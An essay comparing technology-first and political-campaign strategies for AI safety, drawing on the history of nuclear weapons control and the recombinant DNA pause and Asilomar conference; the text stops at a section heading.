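# Building a technology first or organising politically first: the choice in AI safety and its precedents

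## Two ways to influence a new technology

People who expect a new technology to do serious harm can try to build it, or safeguards against it, before others do. They can instead organise voters, officials and professional bodies to restrain it. Physicists faced this choice over nuclear weapons, biologists over genetic engineering and programmers over encryption. AI safety, the field that works to keep artificial intelligence from causing great harm, has tried both. In 2000 some of its founders planned to build a safe AI with a small team, and by the autumn of 2026 people in the field were funding campaigns in the US midterm elections.

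The choice is hardest when money is short. Suppose a group fears a technology that is perhaps ten years away, and has enough money for a laboratory or a political campaign, but not both. If it opens a laboratory, it can hire engineers and start work without anyone's permission. The return on its money then depends mostly on whether the engineering works, though the staff may also publish or leak results that help less careful builders. If it runs a campaign, it has to persuade legislators to restrict something that does not exist yet, and the companies that hope to sell the technology may start organising too. But if the campaign succeeds, the law will also bind people who would have ignored the laboratory's work.

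### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, sorted such plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy is one that a small, well-funded group can carry out without the consent of most others. A majoritarian strategy works only if most members of a large group, such as voters, legislators or researchers, act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy is one that a single defector or small group can defeat.

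The laboratory is a local strategy and the campaign for a law is a majoritarian one. More generally, Yudkowsky counted speeding up a desirable technology as local, slowing down a dangerous one as majoritarian, and halting one altogether as usually unanimous. (He himself leaned towards a local strategy for AI.)

A plan's category depends partly on the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted two examples in *Existential Risks* (2002). For chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a rule that some people break may be good enough, since a few violations do limited damage. For tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. The same treaty text would therefore be a majoritarian plan for the chemicals and a unanimous plan for the machines.

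### Significant power

Significant power is the ability to compel others or to command resources on the scale of a state or a very large company. It is relevant to all three categories because whoever holds it can move a problem from one to another. A government can carry out a local strategy on a larger scale than any private group can. It can also turn a unanimous problem into a majoritarian one. Once a majority of legislators pass a law and inspectors enforce it, the plan no longer depends on everyone cooperating voluntarily.

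Restricting a technology politically is much harder between countries than within one. Bostrom pointed out that national laws in most countries may bring little safety if a few less scrupulous governments continue developing the technology, and that strategic bargaining could make it infeasible to buy them all off even if everyone would gain from a treaty. If inaction would probably lead to an existential catastrophe, he accepted that powerful states might have to pressure the holdouts and eventually use force. A group that relies on such pressure needs the support of a great power, which may well be building the technology itself.

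Enforcement is easier where there is a bottleneck. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* compares attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to human cloning. None of the bans worked completely, but they tended to succeed when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when there was a single point of decision and enforcement. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to get it were strong, and when many parties had a say. A 2006 US law against online gambling was among the more successful. It left online gambling itself legal but stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to the sites, which kept a market aimed at Americans from growing, although some players got round it.

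### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, twenty organisations could each build a dangerous technology, and disaster follows if any one of them does. All twenty promise not to build it, but each has a 5% chance of breaking its promise, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty keep their promises is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the ban will probably fail.

Now suppose a state inspects the builders and punishes defectors, which cuts each builder's chance of defecting to 0.5%. The ban then holds with probability 0.995^20, or about 90%. The table also shows what happens if the technology becomes cheap enough for a hundred organisations to build it.

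| Possible builders | Chance that each defects | Chance that the ban holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 61% |

A majoritarian plan succeeds if more than half of the organisations comply. With the same twenty organisations, each with a 5% chance of not complying, such a plan would fail less than once in ten million times. The organisations are no more honest than before, but a single one that doesn't comply can no longer make the plan fail.

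The independence assumption leaves out the links between builders' choices. Real builders watch one another, so a rumour that one is cheating gives the others less reason to hold back. Their choices can also have shared causes, such as a breakthrough that makes the technology easy and tempts all twenty at once. If each builder's chance of defecting stays at 5%, shared causes make the ban more likely to hold but make its failures worse. In the limiting case, where all twenty defect together or not at all, the ban holds 95% of the time and otherwise collapses completely. The enforcing state is also a shared cause. If it has a 10% chance of losing interest, which would return every builder's chance of defecting to 5%, the chance that the ban holds drops from 90% to about 85%.

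The calculation also leaves out time. If each builder has a 0.5% chance of defecting each year, the chance that the ban survives ten years of steady enforcement is about 37%.

The 5% need not act out of greed, either. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning people agree on what is good but judge a risk differently, and the project goes ahead if even one of them wrongly thinks the risk is acceptable. Sharing information can reduce such defection without any policing. But a voluntary ban also leaves the race to those who ignore it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warns that if those chasing fast breakthroughs keep their pace while everyone else stops to reflect, careful people become less likely to make the breakthroughs first. A campaign that persuades only the conscientious builders could therefore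 make things worse.

A ban that eventually breaks may still be worth having. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this point against Bostrom in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), where he says that he benefits from the locks on his house even though they would not stop a determined burglar. How much a temporary ban is worth depends on whether the years gained are useful, which depends in part on the laboratory research done in that time.

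### Four meanings of "building first"

People who say that they want to build first can mean at least four things, and the plans need different conditions to succeed.

Some people want to build a dangerous technology safely before a careless rival builds it. This makes sense only if being first determines the outcome. If rivals can copy the technology a year later and leave out the precautions, the careful group has mainly shown them that it can be built, and has also added another competitor.

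Others want to build a protective technology, such as a vaccine or a detector. They need the protection to be ready and in use before the danger spreads, but they do not need to beat every rival, and it does not matter much who supplies it.

A group may also build a technology to gain influence over the rules that govern it. Officials regulating something new need advice from people who understand it, and a company with a leading product can expect to be consulted. Sandberg lists shaping regulation and technical standards among the advantages of technologies that arrive early. But this influence matters only if somebody makes rules, so the plan starts as a local strategy and becomes a majoritarian one. Along the way the company acquires customers and investors, who may want different rules from those its founders intended.

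Finally, a group can deploy a technology so widely that a government would have to act against its own citizens to take it back, so the rules have to adapt to the technology. Sandberg notes that an early technology with a critical mass of users creates network effects (each new user makes it more valuable to the rest), which hold back later competitors. Network effects hold back later regulators for much the same reason. The method works equally well for safeguards and hazards, and the builders cannot easily recall the technology if they were wrong.

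### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard for a group to decide when to act on a new technology. Early on, people can change the technology easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

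The late half of the dilemma is as much about politics as about engineering. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people with an interest in keeping a technology form constituencies once it is in use and obstruct attempts to control it. These owners, workers and customers do not exist as a group at the beginning, which is the best argument for campaigning early. The best argument against doing so comes from the early half of the dilemma, because campaigners may demand the wrong thing. Even Soviet censors whose job was to spot military secrets saw no reason in the 1960s to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber, as Sandberg recounts.

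One objection to Collingridge is that people can foresee some harms quite well. Sandberg thinks this is easier when the risk follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. In 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, this was the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its first use in battle. But this was a fairly easy case, because the harm was the weapon's whole purpose and, Sandberg adds, overall interest in such weapons appears low. Collingridge's dilemma still largely applies to technologies with many uses and eager buyers.

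Collingridge's remedy was to worry less about prediction and keep decisions reversible, so that society can still correct a technology after it matures. A campaign that followed this advice might ask for licences that expire, or a duty to keep an older system running, before asking for a ban.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* for a plan to change the order in which technologies arrive, while accepting that most of them will. The aim is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that any ban on a feasible and commercially valuable technology could be complete, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. He thought the pace and sequence of development were easier to influence.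 In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

Sandberg traces the idea to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who lobbied and built at the same time. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg distinguishes protective technologies by how they work. Some modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Some limit the damage without changing the technology. Others replace it with something that does the same job at less risk, as substitutes did for ozone-destroying chemicals.

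The two halves of the plan need different strategies, because slowing a technology takes a majority or a state, while speeding one up may take only one funder. When the aim is to speed up a technology, the arithmetic of the worked example helps the plan instead of hurting it. If twenty funders each have an independent 5% chance of backing a useful safeguard, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Sandberg also expects speeding up a technology to meet less resistance, because researchers fight threats to their funding and welcome new money. This is a considerable advantage for a group that worries about creating its own opponents.

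Nielsen's main objection is that people often cannot agree on which technologies are protective. Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, though apparently defensive, would make it easier for a country to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective. He finds the label reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but much less clear for long-run bets on new ones, which the term was meant to describe. He would have independent people from different backgrounds regularly re-examine each case. A group that has put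 all its money into one laboratory would struggle to do that for itself.

### Questions to ask of each case

A group with money for only one of the two plans can learn from earlier technologies by asking the same questions about each one. Who could act alone, and did they need a state's resources to do it? Did the public become involved before the technology existed, while a few experts still controlled it, or after millions of people were using it or living with its effects? Who organised in opposition, and were they reacting to the campaign or defending an interest they would have defended anyway? By then, could people still change the design, the number of builders or only the rules for use?

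## Nuclear weapons, 1933 to 1963: state power first, a scientists' movement afterwards

Physicists foresaw nuclear weapons more than a decade before anyone used one. Several of them helped a government build the bomb and only afterwards organised to restrain it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, did both. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a few months after fleeing Berlin for London. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, would strike an atom and make it release more than one neutron, which would strike further atoms. The reactions would multiply and release an enormous amount of energy.

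### A secret patent and a ban on publishing

Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British government to keep it secret. Patents normally make inventions public, but British law allowed inventors to assign weapons patents to the Crown in secret. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on AI risk, concluded in 2015 that he may have wanted to hide the technology or to interest the military in it. According to MIRI's *New report*, a summary of conclusions that nobody had separately vetted, the patent achieved neither aim.

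In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about Szilard's motives. Wellerstein thought that Szilard wanted British officials to examine his idea and pay for research, and that they had good reason not to. In 1934 nobody knew of a reaction that released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard planned to begin his search with iridium, fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. This was the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, since officials could have acted cheaply but had no evidence to act on.

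In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron. Szilard realised that fission might release the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction, and he now feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark to stop publishing on the subject, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. Joliot-Curie's team published articles in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939. In the April article, the team reported about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high (the accepted figure is now 2.5) but correctly implied that a chain reaction was possible.

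Any one laboratory could defeat Szilard's publication ban by publishing. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project immediately afterwards. Grace concluded that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. But withholding it might not have delayed them for long. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that three physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission.

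Szilard had more success with later discoveries. He persuaded Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist working in New York, not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. Reactors could make plutonium, one of the two possible materials for a bomb. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, never found their mistake, and relied on heavy water instead. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it. Szilard's secrecy may not explain the German failure, because Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite in an American journal in 1940, though as far as Ord can tell, nobody who needed the result noticed. Grace thought Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

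Secrecy also gave something away. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped appearing in the journals, and guessed why.

### Why the bomb needed a state

In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, delivered it that autumn, and Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a veteran government scientist. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), the committee approved $6,000 for research and took months to pay it out. Its army member told Szilard that morale, not weapons, won wars.

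Wellerstein told Grace that without the letter the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time, because other parts of the government were already looking into fission. Popular histories nonetheless often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration, though Wellerstein conceded that it may have kept some useful scientists from taking other war work.

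British work sped up the American programme. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent its report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He convinced the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, waited until the report reached him through official channels, then took it to Roosevelt, who approved the project and secret funding for it in a single meeting.

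Only a government could have paid for the American atomic bomb project. Ord puts American spending at about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, or roughly $30 billion in total in 2016 dollars. Bush had expected to spend $400 million when he asked for the production money in late 1942. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and about half a million worked on it at some point.

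The industrial work of separating uranium-235 from the rest of natural uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all the scientific work took about 8%. Uranium-235 is the form that works in a bomb, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop the bomb, and only the United States finished one before the war ended. Still, a powerful state could afford the project, which cost about as much as nine days of American war spending.

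A government could therefore build first on its own, but the physicists could start the work only by handing it to a government. Roosevelt reserved decisions about the bomb's use for himself, advised by the vice president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant. Bush and Conant had been scientists but were now administrators, and the group included none of the physicists doing the work.

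### The builders try to control its use

In May 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill. Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and negotiating international control before the war ended. According to the CERN Courier, Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Roosevelt, who usually avoided disagreeing with people face to face, seemed to agree with Bohr when they met in August. In September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret note that rejected Bohr's proposal and called for enquiries into his activities. Einstein suggested to Bohr that they bypass governments and warn leading scientists in other countries. Bohr refused because this would break wartime security rules.

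The physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, who had designed the first reactor, had more time to think about the bomb's use because their main task was nearly done. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck, a German refugee, proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. According to Smith (1976), in *Case study*, supporters of a demonstration hoped to make Japan surrender without losing the moral authority that Washington would need for international control. A government panel of four physicists, including Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

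Szilard tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman, who sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against bombing Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me." In July Szilard gathered about 70 signatures for a petition to Truman. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, held it up, and Truman probably never saw it.

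Szilard had helped to introduce the secrecy that became one of Groves's tools against him. The physicists' voluntary silence of 1939 developed into review by the journals, then civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 military secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Groves used his control of information to win arguments. Bush, Conant and Szilard all thought that the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly soon, but security rules kept them from making the case widely. Groves, who from late 1945 usually predicted that it would take twenty years, persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last.

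### Do only decision-makers affect decisions?

In their report on Szilard and his colleagues, the analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that people who want to affect decisions reliably must make the decisions themselves. Bohr had great prestige and met both leaders in person, and Szilard had expertise and persistence, but neither changed the policy.

Palladium's comparison of Szilard with Bush supports the argument. In 1940 Bush spent months winning over officers, members of Congress and Roosevelt's closest adviser before he asked for a new research agency, which Roosevelt approved in less than ten minutes. Bush's staff were used to a hierarchy, and he generally left policy to the politicians. Szilard had collected signatures, but officials could refuse him without consequence.

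But the people being compared differed in what they asked for as well as in their influence. Oliphant was a foreign visitor with no authority in Washington, yet he helped change American policy because he was offering a government at war a new weapon. Bohr and the Chicago physicists were asking governments to give up an advantage. Bush later made a similar request. He lobbied the secretary of war during the war for international control of the bomb, and in November 1945 he wrote a detailed plan that Byrnes adopted with changes. That effort also failed, although Bush had been one of Roosevelt's few advisers on the subject.

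Luck also mattered. In the spring of 1945 Szilard arranged to see Eleanor Roosevelt, hoping to reach the president through her, but he died before the meeting. There is no strong reason to think Roosevelt would have agreed with Szilard. Still, a handful of wartime cases, all involving the same few leaders, cannot establish a general rule about outsiders.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

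The attack on Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed the bomb to the public, and Congress had to decide who would run the American programme. In October it received the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to write. The bill would have created a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and set heavy penalties for breaking security rules. The House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings and planned no more.

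Physicists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had started forming associations that autumn, and the bill gave them something to oppose. About thirty went to Washington between October and December. They gave interviews and radio talks, wrote articles, spoke to civic groups and explained the basic physics to members of Congress. They formed a national federation and recruited labour unions, churches and women's organisations as allies. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported the bill, so the younger scientists were also campaigning against their most powerful colleagues.

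The timing helped the scientists. Almost everyone in Congress had learned of the bomb only in August, and no nuclear industry yet had jobs and contracts to protect. The scientists were the only large group that understood the subject and could talk about it in public. They needed to stop a bill, which is easier than passing one, and they could do that by persuading a few legislators to ask for more hearings. The committee reopened the hearings for another day, and the bill stalled.

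Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who led a new committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill in December that put the programme under civilian control. The physicist Edward Condon advised McMahon's committee and taught the senators how the technology worked. In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had obtained atomic information through Canada. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves may have been a source for the story. The public increasingly wanted a strong military role, and Truman went along with it.

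Congress passed a compromise, and Truman signed it in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. It gave control of the programme, including weapons production, to five civilian commissioners. A military committee would advise them and could appeal their decisions. The scientists had also wanted freedom to discuss their work, but the Act severely restricted it. It created a category called "restricted data" that covered nearly all information about making weapons or their materials, whoever discovered it. Anyone who passed on such data intending to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

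The outcome contradicts the strong form of Burja and Lerangis's thesis. The scientists held no office, yet they helped to defeat a bill that the War Department and their own leaders supported. The outcome is consistent with a weaker form, because the scientists won where elected officials were already divided and had to vote in public, and even there they got only half of what they wanted. Palladium describes the result as civilian control but not control by scientists.

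Many campaigners also suffered for their prominence. The Act required the FBI to investigate people before they saw restricted data, so an agency could end a nuclear physicist's career by refusing clearance. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which searched for communists and their sympathisers, called Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security. That year the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin. The FBI began investigating Einstein in 1950 and collected over 1,500 pages on him. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, although he had supported the May-Johnson bill.

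The officials who wanted military control and tight secrecy would have fought for them even without the scientists' campaign, so their opposition was not simply counter-mobilisation, in which opponents organise in response to a movement. The War Department had prepared its bill before the scientists came to Washington. Groves had put Szilard under surveillance during the war, and Churchill had called Bohr close to "mortal crimes" in 1944. But the campaign did give investigators a list of prominent people with foreign contacts and left-leaning views, and it probably made those people more attractive targets.

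### Plans for international control

Meanwhile the State Department was working on a plan for international control of atomic energy. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, and Oppenheimer drafted much of their report, which was finished in March 1946. They thought inspections alone would fail, because the same mines and plants served power stations and bombs. They proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

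Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations in June. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal and changed their plan. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a very different proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | An international authority owns them | The authority manages only dangerous activities; private firms can mine | National governments keep them |
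| Order of steps | The United States hands over its bombs and plants in stages | A survey of Soviet resources comes first | Countries destroy all bombs within three months |
| Violations | A balance of plants limits the damage | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | National laws set the penalties; the veto stays |

Neither government would go first. Baruch's survey would have revealed the Soviet Union's uranium resources while the Americans still had their bombs and could back out. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with little means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December the UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

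Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep a weapon that could deter a much larger Soviet army, and believed they could stay ahead. Groves hoped to deny the Soviet Union uranium, and his allies doubted that its damaged economy could bear the cost of a bomb, although Soviet output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

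Public support was wide but not very deep. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, while 90% thought that others would soon have it anyway. Many people believed in a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal. The scientists repeatedly explained that other countries mainly needed money, factories and skilled people, but they changed few minds. Zaidi and Dafoe still advise people who want cooperation to run publicity campaigns, because officials cared about public opinion. Truman committed himself to the principle of international control partly because of domestic pressure, but he could meet that pressure by holding negotiations, whether or not they succeeded.

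Because of secrecy, even the people making policy lacked basic facts. In January 1946 military planners drew up a plan to attack the Soviet Union that required 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Neither Truman nor the public could sensibly judge how much security the bombs provided or how long the American monopoly would last. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts expected the Soviet Union to take four or five years to build a bomb. It tested its first in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

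The experts also made mistakes. Oppenheimer's plan depended partly on treating reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, and other scientists quickly pointed out that this was unlikely to work. The diplomat George Kennan thought the scientists politically naive, and Truman dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby". The scientists were seldom present when plans changed, so Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should be central to drafting policy, but that they may contribute more by learning politics and finding allies than by doing a little more research.

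American scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy made their campaign for international control harder. In 1946 they spent far more effort on the domestic issue than on examining their own government's plan for international control. The domestic fight also polarised the subject along party lines. Conservatives who sided with the military over the Atomic Energy Act tended to side with it against international control as well.

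There is a strong case that even a better movement would have failed, because it needed the consent of both governments and American voters had no influence over Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe think that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They also warn that this is a single case, that a large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their judgement is convincing for a plan that put mines and factories under international ownership, but less so for a modest agreement that each side could check without entering the other's territory.

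### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

The next large campaign asked for such an agreement. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Within about a year and a half, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

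Fallout let campaigners point to harm in people's own homes, which the scientists of 1946 could not do. Strontium-90, a component of fallout, behaves like calcium. It fell on grass, passed into cows' milk and settled in children's bones and teeth. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting baby teeth in 1958, and in 1961 they published measurements showing that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early 1950s. They needed no security clearance, so officials could not win the argument by citing secret information.

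This time, scientists and citizens worked together from the start. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, a citizens' group, bought newspaper advertisements. In November 1961 tens of thousands of women in American cities left their homes and jobs for a one-day protest. Szilard turned to elections, founding the Council for a Livable World in 1962 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard*, 2015). Its members gave money to Senate candidates who supported arms control.

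Supporters of testing fought back. The physicist Edward Teller argued that the health risks were tiny and that the United States needed tests to develop better weapons. Adlai Stevenson proposed a halt to hydrogen bomb tests when he ran for president in 1956, and a Soviet letter that appeared to endorse the idea embarrassed him. He lost, although he would very probably have lost without the proposal too. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that Pauling name the people who had gathered signatures for his petition, and he refused.

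The three nuclear powers had stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. They had tried to negotiate a complete ban but disagreed about inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering at most three. The same conflict between checking and secrecy had weakened the Baruch Plan.

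A ban on tests in the atmosphere could be checked without inspectors entering the testing country, because aircraft and ground stations could detect such tests from outside. American scientists had developed some of the detection methods in the late 1940s. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

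Fear of fallout made the treaty popular, and President John F. Kennedy spoke about children's health when he defended it on television. But it is hard to say how much the campaign achieved by itself. By then, nine years after the *Lucky Dragon*, both superpowers had tested very large bombs and learned to test underground, and the treaty required them to give up much less than the Baruch Plan would have.

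To win his military chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty did not limit the number of weapons, and the American stockpile grew until 1967. France and China did not sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. Once fallout no longer contaminated milk, many people who had joined the campaign against testing to protect their children turned to other causes.

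## Genetic engineering, 1973 to today: a scientists' pause, industry's crops and public opposition

The biologists who developed recombinant DNA warned of its possible dangers before anyone had sold a product or reported an injury, whereas the nuclear physicists campaigned in public only after a government had used the bomb. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They insert it into a living cell, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the new DNA whenever it divides.

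### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed Pollack's worries at first, but he discussed them with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later, according to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

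In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two scientists in California, made the technique much easier. Researchers began ringing Berg to ask for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the dangers. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might produce toxic, cancer-causing or antibiotic-resistant organisms, and promised a conference early the next year. Laboratories around the world complied, officially or unofficially, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the dispute.

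A single laboratory could have broken this pause, just as Joliot-Curie's broke Szilard's publication ban in 1939. The pause probably held because Berg asked for much less than Szilard had, only a few months' delay for a short list of experiments, and because no war was coming in which the technique might be decisive. But some people already expected to make money from the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

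### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were American men, and Berg seems to have chosen them largely himself. A few lawyers and journalists came too. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but none of its members attended. One member said that having "one left guy" among 150 people would have been a set-up.

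The organisers kept the agenda narrow. The virologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then ruled out discussing the subject. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out of the final statement. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme based on the technique. The participants also said little about altering human genes, which had worried many of the young scientists who first debated Berg's plans.

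Even with this agenda, they deadlocked over risks nobody could measure. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers stayed up late writing a statement, and nearly everyone accepted it the next day.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: scientists should make containment part of the design of every experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement sorted experiments into four levels and listed some that nobody should do yet.

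| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside |
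| High | Work that could create a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, thoroughly tested bacteria |
| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Wait for better containment |

The most original precaution was to breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a spill would do little harm even if someone had underestimated the risk. Under the statement, scientists were also to move experiments up or down the scale as they learned more, which kept the rules reversible at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma.

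The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work with recombinant DNA, issued its first guidelines on 23 June 1976. They drew heavily on the Asilomar statement and graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. The NIH could withhold grants from scientists who ignored the rules, but it had no such power over private companies.

### The Cambridge council dispute

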